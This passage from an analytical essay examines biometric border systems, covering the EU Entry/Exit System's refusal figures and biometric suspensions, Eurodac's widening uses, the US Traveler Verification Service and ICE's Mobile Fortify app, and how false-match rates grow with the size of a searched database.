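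Neither figure gives the success rate of Article 27 searches. Many crossings are exits or repeat visits that need only verification, and the Commission did not say how many searches officers ran. Its count may also include impostors whom officers caught because their faces did not match a stored image. The hundred cases in eleven weeks show that the system found some frauds, but not how many of them only a search could have found.

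The Commission's best example comes from Romania, where biometric checks showed that one traveller was using two identities with separate documents (The Brussels Times, *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks*, 2026). Further inquiries found that different Schengen countries had already refused that person entry three times. In *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026*, a note from a German criminal-law institute, Wahl (2026) judges that the case would probably have gone undetected without the EES.

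That judgement is plausible. Each document could have passed inspection on its own, and a search under one name would not have found a refusal recorded under the other. Biometrics connected the two identities, and the inquiries that followed uncovered the refusals, which shows why border authorities want both identification and cross-checking. But the published account omits what first made the officers suspicious and whether both documents were genuine.

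The Commission has more often cited the total number of refusals. When the EES became fully operational on 10 April 2026, the Commission reported more than 52 million entries and exits and over 27,000 refusals, almost 700 of them involving people it considered security threats, according to *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles. The Brussels Times published later totals in August, in *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026), as did the Bosnian newspaper Oslobođenje in September, in *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026).

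| Date of report | Entries and exits | Refusals | Refused as security risks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | Over 13.3 million | Nearly 7,000 by mid-December | Not stated | dpa |
| 30 March 2026 | Over 45 million | Over 24,000 | Over 600 | The Brussels Times |
| 10 April 2026 | Over 52 million | Over 27,000 | Almost 700 | PubAffairs Bruxelles |
| 21 August 2026 | Over 160 million | Over 50,000 | Over 1,500 | The Brussels Times |
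| 29 September 2026 | 210 million | 70,000 | About 2,000 | Oslobođenje |

The last row needs some caution. The 210 million probably includes both entries and exits, as the earlier totals did, although Oslobođenje describes it as people who entered the EU. Refusals also rose by roughly 20,000 in less than six weeks, almost as many as in the preceding nineteen weeks. Busier borders, wider use of the system or a change in how the Commission counted could explain some of that rise.

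### Why most refusals say little about identification

An officer can refuse entry for many reasons unrelated to a hidden identity. The EU agency that runs the EES, eu-LISA (2026), published a breakdown of the 19,985 refusals the system recorded between January and March 2026.

| Ground for refusal | Refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions of stay not justified | 7,202 | 36% |
| Already stayed three months in a six-month period | 4,353 | 22% |
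| Entry-refusal alert in the Schengen Information System | 2,705 | 14% |
| No valid visa or residence permit | 2,657 | 13% |
| Insufficient money for the stay | 1,401 | 7% |
| No valid travel document | 635 | 3% |
| Considered a public threat | 473 | 2% |
| Alert in a national register | 342 | 2% |
| False travel document | 142 | 0.7% |
| False visa or residence permit | 58 | 0.3% |
| Refused to give biometric data | 17 | 0.1% |

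Officers usually find the most common reason for refusal by asking a traveller why she has come and not accepting the answer. They don't need a fingerprint search for that, or to check for a visa or enough money. Later figures, which the Commission gave to Politico, have a similar pattern. According to The Connexion's *EES*, an article on those figures, 16,383 of 43,728 refusals were for insufficient justification and 8,739 for overstaying.

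The alerts are better evidence for cross-checking. Schengen and national alerts led to about 3,000 refusals in three months, 15 times as many as false documents and false visas did. Officers can find an alert by looking up the traveller's name, and they used the Schengen Information System long before the EES existed. These refusals support the case for consulting other records, but they don't show that officers needed the EES to find the alerts.

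Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, attributed all 70,000 refusals in the September total to incorrect or false documents, according to Oslobođenje. But in eu-LISA's breakdown for the first quarter, false documents and false visas accounted for 1% of refusals. Including every missing or invalid passport, visa and permit raises the share to about 17%.

Identification may contribute to more refusals than that 1%, because the statistics give the legal reason for each refusal but not the step that uncovered it. If a fingerprint search shows that a traveller has used up her 90 days under another name, the officer may record an overstay. If the search leads to a police alert, the officer may record the alert. Successful searches could therefore have led to refusals in several of the categories.

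Recording every crossing may help officers detect overstays. By 20 April 2026 the refusals included nearly 7,000 overstayers, according to a Commission report described in The Connexion's *EES flags nearly 7,000 Schengen overstayers since launch* (2026). During the roll-out, which ended on 9 April, the temporary rules in *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) required officers to disregard the system's automatic calculation of days because its records were incomplete. Officers therefore probably identified most of these overstayers from passport stamps or by reading the entry and exit records themselves.

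SchengenTracker's *EU Border Refusals Surge, Illegal Stays Decline in 2025*, a travel website's summary of Eurostat data, reports 132,600 refusals at the EU's borders in 2025. The EES recorded only 8,180 refusals that year, according to eu-LISA. The two counts may cover slightly different borders, but officers evidently refused many people without the new system.

Refusal records also help less against second identities than one would expect from their number, because some contain no biometrics. Under Article 18, when officers refuse someone who has no earlier file with biometrics, they normally add biometrics only if the reason was a false document, an alert or a threat to internal security. If they turn away a first-time visitor because she can't justify her trip, they record only her name and passport details. Another country's officers can find that refusal if she tries again on the same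 passport, but a fingerprint search can't connect her to it if she returns under another name. The temporary roll-out law called more broadly for biometrics in refusal records at crossings equipped to take them, but that rule lapsed in April.

### When queues stop the search

The case for identification depends on officers taking fingerprints, but the roll-out law allowed countries to start slowly. Each country had to register at least 10% of its expected crossings by day 30, 35% by day 90 and 50% by day 150. By day 170, it had to register every traveller covered by the system. Biometrics were optional for the first 60 days and were required at every crossing point only from day 150.

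Countries could also suspend the system where it broke down or queues grew too long. Portugal did so at Lisbon airport in December 2025 after long delays, as The International reported in *EU Entry/Exit System Set for April 9 Launch*. After the roll-out, countries could no longer stop recording crossings altogether, but they could stop registering biometrics when traffic was exceptionally heavy. This option was to last 90 days and would be extended automatically by 60 more if fewer than 80% of the files from the roll-out contained biometric data.

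*NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit System* (Corry, 2026) reports that the option lasted the full 150 days, until 6 September 2026. If the extension followed the rule, more than a fifth of the files created during the roll-out had neither a facial image nor fingerprints, so officers can't search fingerprints against them.

Over the summer, the system's daily operation fell further short of its formal completion. In July the EU rejected requests from airlines and airports to suspend the EES, while acknowledging queues at 20 "difficult spots", as Corry (2026) reported in *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*. Two days later, Euronews' *Nine European countries urge EU to ease EES border checks* (2026) reported that governments were asking for relief too. Rowland's *France-UK travel* (2026) reported that at the end of the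 month, travellers using Dover, Eurotunnel and Eurostar were still not having their biometrics collected because the registration kiosks were not ready. In August, border authorities said they had to switch the system off when traveller numbers overwhelmed it, according to Macdonald's *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (2026).

The legal option to suspend biometrics then expired, but the suspensions continued. In September the Commission informally let nine countries delay full checks at busy airports: Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland. Corry reported no new deadline. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Lets Nine Schengen Countries Delay Full EES Biometric Checks* (2026) reported that "at least nine" countries could temporarily suspend biometric collection at some crossings. Liang's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES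 biometric checks* (2026) reported that the Commission had earlier insisted there would be no extension.

These gaps weaken identification far more than they weaken cross-checking. An officer who takes no fingerprints can still search for the traveller's name and passport number, find an alert and record the crossing, but can't test whether the traveller has another identity. If only some crossings collect fingerprints, people with a second identity can avoid the search by choosing their route, which Wayman wanted mandatory systems to prevent.

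They may keep that advantage on their next visit. After a technical failure, Article 21 requires officers to add the missing biometrics at the traveller's next crossing, while Article 23 doesn't list a file without biometrics among the situations that allow an identification search. An officer could perhaps treat such a file as a failed verification or a reason for doubt. But if the officer simply adds the traveller's face and fingerprints to the file, a second identity could be established in the EES without anyone having searched for the first.

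### The Commission's defence and the missing figures

The Commission has answered critics by saying that the system makes Europe safer and that countries can manage the queues. In January 2026 its spokesperson Markus Lammert called the EES "a very big step forward for the EU and our collective security", as The Local reported in *EU delays full rollout of EES border system over travel chaos concerns* (2026). Lammert also pointed out that countries can suspend parts of it. Brunner has argued that the authorities now know exactly who enters the EU, when and where, and who has to leave.

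In October, airlines and airports proposed six changes to reduce delays, including wider use of registration before travellers reach the border, according to *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026). They object to how the system works in practice, and a government could accept all six proposals and still search fingerprints. Faster registration would even strengthen the case for identification, because officers would have less reason to suspend it.

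Neither side shows how often the search stops the wrong person. The quarterly statistics that the law requires from eu-LISA cover overstayers, refusals, revoked and extended stays, and exemptions from fingerprinting, but not the number of identification searches, matches or false alarms. The hundred identity-fraud cases could have come from 120 matches or from 10,000, and those two totals would justify very different opinions of the system. The remaining matches would be renewed passports, legal name changes and mistaken matches.

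EU Regulation 2017/2226 already defines a suitable measure, the false positive identification rate (FPIR), as the proportion of returned matches that do not belong to the traveller. The usual FPIR is a proportion of searches instead. The EU's version is more useful for judging a match that an officer has just received, but it isn't on the list of quarterly statistics.

False matches are only one kind of mistake. In November 2026 the government of Gibraltar said it had received 895 emails from residents about incorrect registrations in the EES, and that it was working with the Commission to remove them. GBC's *895 reports of incorrect EES registrations received by Government* (2026) does not attribute them to biometric errors. But Brunner's claim that the authorities know exactly who has entered and who must leave depends on EES records being correct.

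The other missing figure is how many frauds officers would have caught with documents and name searches alone. A count of detected cases can't supply it, partly because a biometric search may deter people from trying a second identity. A low count could then mean that the system works well, that the fraud was always rare or that the search misses most of it.

The suspensions offer one way to measure how many second identities documents and name searches miss. Many travellers whom officers registered without fingerprints in 2026 will return and give them. If officers searched those prints against the existing files, they could count the people who already had a record under another name and had passed the earlier checks, as well as the false alarms. The count of second identities would be a minimum, because it would leave out anyone who never came back.

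## The case that stored records matter more than the function performed

A government can find travellers who use two names only by keeping the fingerprints or photographs of all travellers. Civil-liberties groups and some scholars of borders think regulators should worry more about this collection than about the type of comparison. A central database built for verification already contains the images needed for identification, so whoever controls it can later search it to identify people.

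*Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Israel, 2020), a report for the Canadian internet-policy clinic CIPPIC, argues that governments find face recognition easiest to introduce at borders, where people already expect intrusive checks, and then reuse it for criminal investigations, proof of identity and even customer service. It concludes that governments should adopt no new face recognition at borders for now and should re-examine the systems they already have.

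*Building the biometric state*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, traces the same pattern across EU law. Legislators first required biometrics from asylum seekers, then from residents and visa applicants, and finally from visitors who need no visa. Statewatch accepts that the databases may help against crime and irregular migration. It mainly fears that police will use them for street checks, which would fall mostly on ethnic minorities because officers often treat skin colour as a sign of immigration status. The geographer Louise Amoore argued in *Biometric Borders* (2006) that biometrics make the border portable, since officials can check people's bodies in any street or office.

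Even if officers can retrieve a stored photograph only by passport number, engineers can convert the system to identification without photographing visitors again. They would calculate a template from each stored photograph and let officers search with a face alone.

Few people dispute that stored records make wider use possible. Critics also predict that governments will use them more widely, and that prediction needs evidence.

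### How Eurodac's purpose changed

Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum, is the critics' oldest European example. Under EU rules, usually only one country has to examine an asylum claim, often the first one the person entered. If a man applies in Germany after applying in Italy, a search of his fingerprints finds the Italian record, and Germany can ask Italy to take him back. The EU adopted the Eurodac law in 2000 for this purpose and has replaced it twice.

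| Law | Whose biometrics it stores | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2725/2000, in operation from 2003 | Fingerprints of asylum applicants (10 years) and people caught crossing a border irregularly (2 years), from age 14 | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim |
| Regulation 603/2013, applied from July 2015 | The same groups, with 18 months for irregular crossers | The same, plus police searches in terrorism and serious crime cases |
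| Regulation 2024/1358, applied from June 2026 | Fingerprints and faces from age six, now including people found staying illegally (5 years); irregular crossers also stay on file for 5 years | Asylum, control of irregular migration, returns, police searches and support for other EU databases |

The 2013 law required police to search their national fingerprint files, other EU countries' police files and the Visa Information System before searching Eurodac. They also needed reasonable grounds to think that Eurodac would substantially help in a specific case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected in 2012 that the fact that the fingerprints had already been collected was no reason to use them for something else.

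The current law also adds names and copies of identity documents to the records, and it lets police search by such details as well as by biometrics. The European Commission proposed most of this expansion in 2016. Statewatch quotes the Commission's aim of a database "for wider migration purposes" and says a key goal was to increase deportations.

Eurodac is strong evidence that purposes expand. If a teenager gave his fingerprints in 2010 so that officials could decide which country should handle his asylum claim, the police could be searching them in 2016. But Eurodac doesn't show verification turning into identification, because it has always compared one person's prints with many people's. The changes were in who could search, for what reason and whose records they would find. A regulator who looked only at the function would have noticed none of them, which supports the critics' broader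 case that function is a poor guide to risk.

In the EU's favour, legislators made each change in a published law after a public debate, and police used their new access sparingly at first. Police ran hundreds of searches a year in the late 2010s, while national authorities sent Eurodac almost 645,000 sets of fingerprints in 2020, according to Statewatch.

### When police may search the Entry/Exit System

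The original 2017 law for the EES included police access, whereas Eurodac's purpose had to be changed later to allow it. Critics can reply that by 2017 Eurodac had made police access to migration databases seem normal.

Under Article 32 of that law, police may consult the EES only to prevent, detect or investigate terrorism or another serious crime. The crime must be on the list used for European arrest warrants and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The search must be necessary and proportionate in a specific case, and police need evidence or reasonable grounds to think it will help.

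If detectives find an unknown fingerprint at a murder scene in Lyon, the law as adopted in 2017 requires them to search French databases first. They must also start a search of other EU countries' police fingerprint systems, but they can go ahead if it is still unfinished after two days. They then send a reasoned request to a central access point, an office that checks whether the request meets the conditions, which a request about a minor theft would not. If the office approves the request, it runs the search, and a match gives the detectives the traveller's file.

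In an emergency that threatens someone's life, the office runs the search at once and then checks the request within seven working days. If it finds the search was unjustified, everyone who received the data must erase it. The office must act independently, but it may belong to the same organisation as the detectives.

Police can also search the EES with a face alone, which Article 27 forbids border officers to do. The facial image that a border officer uses for a one-to-one check on a returning visitor is therefore already part of a gallery for criminal investigations. It stays there for three years after her last recorded exit, or for five years after her permitted stay ends if the system has no record of her leaving.

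### How the US Traveler Verification Service works

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which inspects travellers, uses a single face-matching system, the Traveler Verification Service (TVS), at airports, seaports and land crossings. Despite its name, TVS usually works by searching a gallery. The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the rule under which CBP now photographs foreign travellers, describes the process.

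Suppose 200 people are on a flight from Frankfurt to Chicago. The airline sends CBP the passenger list in advance. CBP searches for those passengers in the photographs it already has from passport, visa and immigration applications and from earlier border inspections. Software converts the matching photographs into templates and stores these templates in a cloud system as the gallery for that flight.

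At passport control in Chicago, a camera photographs each traveller, and the software searches the gallery for that face. If it finds a match, the department considers the traveller's identity verified. The match also starts the checks of travel history and law-enforcement records, which officers used to start from the passport. An officer then decides whether to admit her. If the software finds no match, the officer examines her passport and may take her fingerprints.

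Departures work much the same way, except that an airline or airport may own the camera. Some airlines accept a match instead of a boarding pass. If a match fails, a CBP team gets an alert on a mobile device and can come to the gate.

CBP's Traveler Verification Service (TVS) performs identification, though "verification" describes the purpose of its search. In Mansfield and Wayman's terms, the traveller makes an implicit positive claim, "I am one of the passengers on this list", and the search tests it. Unlike a one-to-one check, TVS can mistake her for another passenger and open the wrong file.

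TVS also resembles the 48-hour airport database that the European Data Protection Board rejected. Although the Board's opinion excluded border control, its objection to central storage would apply more strongly to TVS, because the photographs in each flight's temporary gallery come from permanent government files.

People who cross a land border on foot don't appear on a passenger list, so CBP compares them one-to-one with their travel documents where it can. EPIC, an American privacy group, counted 163 land crossings with face recognition for pedestrians by October 2024. CBP may also use photographs taken at a particular crossing to build a local gallery of foreigners who often cross there.

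The clearest support for the critics' argument about verification is what the rule already allows. CBP can compare a Mexican commuter with her own border card, keep the photograph and later put it in a gallery, without any change in the law.

### What CBP keeps

The rule took effect on 26 December 2025. Before then, CBP could photograph departing non-citizens only in pilot programmes at a limited number of airports and seaports, and it exempted some groups, including young children. It may now photograph every non-citizen, including permanent residents, who enters or leaves by any route. The Department of Homeland Security expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years.

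US citizens can ask for a manual passport check instead. If they use the camera, CBP promises to discard the new photograph within 12 hours of verifying their identity and citizenship. It sends non-citizens' photographs to the department's central biometric database, where they can stay for up to 75 years. A dual national who travels on her foreign passport counts as a non-citizen unless she can prove her US citizenship. Airlines and airports must delete their copies as soon as they have sent them to CBP.

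The camera and software are the same for everyone, so a citizen's protection depends on what CBP does with her photograph after the match. The 12-hour rule doesn't cover her passport photograph, which the government keeps and can put in a gallery for her next flight.

According to the same rule, biometrics may also reveal when one person has travelled on documents from two countries, and the system can help find criminals, suspected terrorists and people who entered without inspection. Few of these aims are new, but verification, which only checks whether a traveller matches one passport, would not achieve most of them.

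### From the border to the street

In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face or photographs their fingerprints, and the app returns possible matches. According to 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which drew on leaked emails, the face recognition comes from the CBP system that normally photographs people entering or leaving the country.

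The gallery is far larger than a passenger list. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* reported, based on user manuals, that the app connects records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and individual states. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a higher figure than 200 million, probably because it counts all the face images in the government databases behind the app. Bloomberg also reported that agents had used those images while detaining American protesters.

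*You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, a 404 Media article, cites an internal document that describes the app as a way to verify identity and immigration status. But an agent who scans a stranger has no claimed identity to verify. The app first identifies the person, and then their immigration records are cross-checked.

The document also sets different rules for the new photographs from those at the airport.

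| Who is photographed | Can she refuse? | How long the government may keep the new photograph |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at a border or departure gate | Yes | 12 hours after CBP verifies her identity and citizenship |
| Non-citizen at a border or departure gate | Generally no | 75 years |
| Anyone scanned with Mobile Fortify | No | 15 years |

Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes a passage confirming that CBP keeps even photographs that match nobody, including those of citizens. CBP stores them in the Automated Targeting System, which it uses to decide whom to inspect more closely. It can therefore delete a citizen's picture within hours of her flight but keep another picture of her for 15 years because an agent stopped her outside the airport.

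In a January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago alleged that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that by June the department planned to extend the technology to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. Two weeks later, Anderson (2026) found in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some officers already had it.

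Mobile Fortify fits the critics' prediction better than Eurodac does. People provided many of its photographs to get a passport or visa, or to pass an inspection, and agents now use them to identify strangers in the street. The department made this change internally, and the public learned the details from leaks and records requests. When Eurodac expanded, EU citizens at least had a published proposal to debate.

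Still, the app doesn't prove that TVS caused the change. The State Department and the FBI had large photograph collections, and ICE could have bought other matching software. The border system contributed a working search service and fairly recent photographs of people who had crossed the border.

### A proposal to "build profiles"

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (31 August 2026) recommends collecting more biometrics by finishing the entry-exit system. The system's main gaps are at land borders, where CBP photographs few people in vehicles and few people leaving. The committee wants foreigners to leave through official crossings so that CBP can "collect biometrics and build profiles".

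The committee doesn't define a profile. A modest interpretation is that it means a complete travel record, since the same recommendation includes knowing who is in the country, for how long, why and when they leave. An entry record without an exit record does little to show who has overstayed. But the committee also wants the system to help find foreign terrorists and intelligence operatives, which would require judgements about people as well as dates of travel. It cites the Schengen area as a model for exit checks, so the EU's system is now part of the argument for expanding the American one.

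The committee insists on safeguards for "the privacy and civil liberties of Americans". It rejects the kind of surveillance authoritarian states practise and asks for rigorous oversight where intelligence and law enforcement work more closely together. It does not offer similar assurances to the foreign travellers whose profiles CBP would build.

The biometrics industry has been more cautious on this point. Its trade association, IBIA, supports more biometric screening at land borders but asked Congress for safeguards on the profiling of travellers, according to *Biometrics industry urges Congress to expand border screening* (Kimery, 2026). The committee's proposal is only a recommendation, so it is evidence of what some legislators want from border records, not of what CBP does with them.

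### Whether the limits hold

Authorities reply that the danger of a database depends on its rules. The law can restrict its purposes and set deletion dates, logs can record who opened a file, and auditors can inspect the logs. The EES has all these safeguards, and national data protection authorities must audit its use at least every three years. In the United States, CBP publishes privacy assessments and forbids airlines from keeping travellers' photographs. According to the Vanderbilt Law School article, the Department of Homeland Security also defended Mobile Fortify on these grounds, citing "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access, use and retention.

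There is also a democratic argument for allowing changes of purpose. If a parliament decides that police should be able to search border records after a murder, its decision isn't an abuse merely because an earlier parliament hadn't thought of it. On this view, critics are wrong to treat every change of purpose as a broken promise, because some are reasonable responses to new problems. The argument is stronger for Eurodac than for Mobile Fortify, which no legislature specifically approved. It is also weak when applied to asylum seekers and foreign visitors, who can't vote for the parliament that changes the rules.

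The American record on security and access is poor. In 2019 hackers stole traveller photographs that a CBP subcontractor had copied to its own network without permission. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that CBP had failed to protect 184,000 facial images (Roll Call, *Privacy of biometric data in DHS hands in doubt, inspector general says*, 2020). CBP had a rule against such copying but no effective way to stop it. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners.

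*Surprise, surprise* (Dent, August 2026) reported allegations that CBP officers had abused databases that can draw on face recognition and number-plate readers. Access logs can help uncover this kind of misuse, but usually only after it has happened. The Department of Homeland Security has acknowledged that some places lacked proper notices about the cameras, and that some citizens complained that staff had sent them for extra inspection or told them they couldn't board because they declined a photograph.

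Audits have brought some improvement, though much remained to fix. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the inspector general had closed one recommendation on CBP's access controls after receiving evidence of the work, but kept another open until CBP could show that its new monitoring worked. The inspector general also wanted proof that CBP had analysed more than 100 possible attack routes and removed unnecessary access.

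Some limits on what stored records can be used for have held, mostly outside border control. Israel (2020) cited Australia's identity-matching service as a national identity system that could become a tool for general surveillance, but the 2023 Act narrowly limited one-to-many searches. A French court upheld the decree that ruled out searches by face or fingerprint.

The Dutch government went further in 2011, when it stopped storing passport applicants' fingerprints and had the existing ones deleted. It had planned a central register that investigators could use, but the plan met objections in parliament, and too many prints failed to match in tests.

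These cases are evidence that a gallery doesn't inevitably become a search tool. In each, a parliament or court outside the agency that ran the database had a chance to object, and the people in the database were mostly citizens. Eurodac and Mobile Fortify, whose uses grew, mainly target foreigners, though Mobile Fortify also affects citizens. So few cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the political position of the people in a database matters at least as much as the wording of its purpose clause.

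### What would settle the dispute

Both sides choose examples that suit them. A fairer test would start with every biometric border and identity database that governments adopted or proposed over, say, 25 years. Researchers would record each one's original purposes, users, age limits and deletion periods, then count later expansions and restrictions. They would have to include abandoned systems like the Dutch one, because a list of surviving databases would exaggerate how often uses expand. They should also compare databases protected only by law with systems that keep the template on the traveller's document or device.

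Outsiders could separately test whether agencies obey their current rules. An auditor could note when consenting US citizens passed a TVS camera, then check 12 hours later whether CBP or the airline still had any copy of the new photographs. The auditor could also check a random sample of Mobile Fortify scans to see how often agents had a recorded reason for the stop and how often the person was a citizen.

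The EES will provide some of this evidence if governments publish it. The 2017 law requires each country and Europol, the EU's police agency, to report every year how many times police asked for access, what types of crime they were investigating and how many searches identified someone. They must also report how often a later check rejected a police claim of emergency. A small number of requests, nearly all for grave crimes, would support the authorities' case. Critics would have the better case if requests grew quickly while few led to an identification, or if legislators lowered the three-year sentence threshold or extended the three-year deletion period.

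Even with complete figures, people would still disagree about how much weight to give a rare but serious misuse. A government can delete a database if its successor looks dangerous, but only before it loses power. Someone who thinks such misuse is unlikely may accept central storage to catch people with second identities, but people from a country where officials have used registers to find and persecute minorities may refuse it even if every audit so far has been clean.

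## How errors grow with the number of records searched

Storing more travellers' records makes searches less accurate as well as easier to misuse. A search of 50 million records gives the software 50 million chances to mistake a traveller for someone else, compared with one chance in a one-to-one check. Engineers can compensate by raising the similarity score required for a match, but the software then misses more of the people it should find.

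### From one comparison to a search

Imagine a first-time visitor who has no record in the gallery. When the software compares her with a stranger's record, the chance that it wrongly reports a match is the false match rate (FMR), so the chance that it correctly reports no match is 1 − FMR. Her search returns nothing only if all *N* comparisons go right. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − FMR multiplied by itself *N* times. Otherwise the search returns at least one wrong person, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

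FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of biometric software, gives this formula and an approximation. When *N* × FMR is far below 1, the FPIR is roughly *N* × FMR, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the share of searches that return a false match.

The EU's accuracy rules for verification in the Entry/Exit System (EES) use an FMR of 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000. The table shows what would happen if officers searched a gallery at the same threshold.

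| Records searched | Chance of returning at least one wrong person | Average number of wrong records returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 5 |
| 50 million | Practically 100% | 25,000 |

A threshold that works well at a passport gate is therefore too loose for searching a large database. For a search of 50 million records to return a wrong person only 0.1% of the time, the FMR has to be about 0.001 divided by 50 million, or 2 in 100 billion, which is 25 million times lower than the rate for verification. Galleries built from passenger lists avoid most of this problem because they are small. In 2021 NIST found that several algorithms could match departing passengers to stored photographs with at least 99.5% accuracy.

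The threshold also has to suit the size the gallery will reach. If an operator tunes a system to an FPIR of 0.1% at 5 million records and never changes the threshold, the FPIR will be about 1% at 50 million. The EES gains records with every new visitor, so a low FPIR in its first year may not last until its third.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the software compares the traveller with every record, uses one threshold throughout, has the same FMR for every pair of people and makes its errors independently. According to NIST, most search algorithms run as a series of one-to-one comparisons, but a significant minority don't. Testers can measure the errors of those algorithms only by running searches.

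A bad image can cause many errors at once, so errors are not fully independent either. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) showed that very low-resolution pictures can get high match scores against pictures of strangers. Suppose that one traveller in ten has an FMR of 0.5% and everyone else has an FMR of zero. The average is still 0.05%, but only about 10% of searches in a gallery of 1,000 produce a false match, rather than 39%. However, those errors all fall on the same tenth of travellers, whom the search wrongly matches almost every time.

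This may be why a version of the formula somewhat overestimated the false positives in the face searches that Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) ran for *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*. The formula is better for showing how strict a threshold must be than for predicting exactly how many travellers a search will stop.

Relatives cause the opposite problem. Grother names twins and siblings as one source of high scores between different people, and notes that 3.2% of babies born in the United States in 2022 were twins, triplets or more. Because families travel together, a man's brother is far more likely to be in the same border database than a random lookalike. No realistic face-matching threshold will reliably separate identical twins.

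### Why more fingers help

NIST notes that any one algorithm can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, engineers need better software, better images or more information about each person.

Friedman, Djanian and colleagues (2020) measured how accuracy changes with the size of the gallery, the set of records searched, in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*. They created artificial people, each described by a set of numerical features, and counted how often a search ranked the right person first. With only ten features, the success rate fell from about 58% in a gallery of 1,000 to under 15% in a gallery of 64,000. Each doubling of the gallery lowered the rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Adding features restored the success rate, and the number needed grew slowly, with the logarithm of the gallery's size. Error rates for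 one-to-one verification showed no systematic change as the gallery grew.

Comparing more fingers makes false matches rarer. Suppose that strangers match on any one finger once in 1,000 comparisons. If the fingers were independent, strangers would match on all four fingers of a hand once in a trillion comparisons. But a system that required every finger to match would also miss more people. If each finger fails to match its own record 1% of the time, about 4% of people would fail on at least one of the four. Designers therefore usually combine the scores, so that three strong matches can outweigh one smudged print.

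The United States learned from its US-VISIT programme, which began in 2004, that it was useful to take prints from more fingers. Officers took prints of foreign visitors' two index fingers and searched them against a watchlist of criminals and suspected terrorists. In a 2005 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja of Stanford University modelled the check as a game. The government chooses its matching rules, subject to a limit on the average time inspectors can spend on each legitimate visitor. A terrorist group then sends someone with worn or scarred fingertips, because software has most trouble with poor prints.

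In their model, the existing two-finger search caught such a person 53% of the time. Adjusting the threshold to the quality of each visitor's prints raised this to 73%, and using more than two fingers for visitors with poor prints raised it to 95%. Hiring more inspectors made little difference to the two-finger methods. These are model estimates, not airport results, but they show why an average miss rate can mislead when an opponent can choose whom to send.

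The Department of Homeland Security announced in July 2005 that it would move to collecting ten fingerprints, and it began doing so at airports in late 2007. It expected ten prints to produce fewer false matches as the database grew. They also let investigators search for a match to a print left at a crime scene or a terrorist hideout, which could come from any finger.

India's national identity programme takes ten fingerprints and two iris scans from each person to stop anyone from enrolling twice. According to eu-LISA's *Biometrics in Large-Scale IT* (2015), the programme searched 4 million people against 84 million records, and the software wrongly flagged 2,309 of them as duplicates, an FPIR of about 0.057%. It missed 11 of 31,399 real duplicates, or 0.035%. By the formula, that FPIR corresponds to an FMR of about 7 in a trillion. The FMR of 2 in 100 billion that a 50-million-record search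 needs is therefore achievable with enough biometric data from each person.

The European Commission's 2013 proposal for the Entry/Exit System (EES) required ten fingerprints, but the 2016 revision replaced them with four fingerprints and a facial image, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for Entry/Exit System*. Taking four prints is quicker and collects less about each traveller, but it also leaves less data to compare in a search.

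### The accuracy limits for the EES

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* sets the accuracy the EES must achieve. For each function, it fixes a rate of false matches or false positives and caps the share of true matches the software may miss.

| Function | Biometric | Rate of wrong matches | Cap on missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fingerprints | FMR 0.05% | FNMR below 0.5% |
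| Verification | Face | FMR 0.05% | FNMR below 1% |
| Identification | Fingerprints | FPIR 0.1% | FNIR below 1.5% |
| Identification | Fingerprints and face | FPIR 0.1% | FNIR below 1% |

The 0.1% limit for searches is much stricter than it looks, because each search may involve millions of comparisons. The software can meet it partly because searches use more biometric data from each person. According to slides by eu-LISA (2022), a verification can use one, two or four fingers or just the face, while a search uses at least four fingers, with or without the face.

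The Decision sets no limit on how often a search that uses only a face may return the wrong traveller. Border officers may not run such searches, but police may, for example by searching the EES with a picture from a security camera.

eu-LISA has to measure accuracy at least once a month, using real data from every country. The process starts with an ordinary verification that links a traveller to her file. To measure the FPIR, the system then leaves her file out and searches all the others. Any result counts as a false positive, since the right answer is no longer there. To measure the false negative identification rate (FNIR), it puts her file back and counts the searches that fail to return it.

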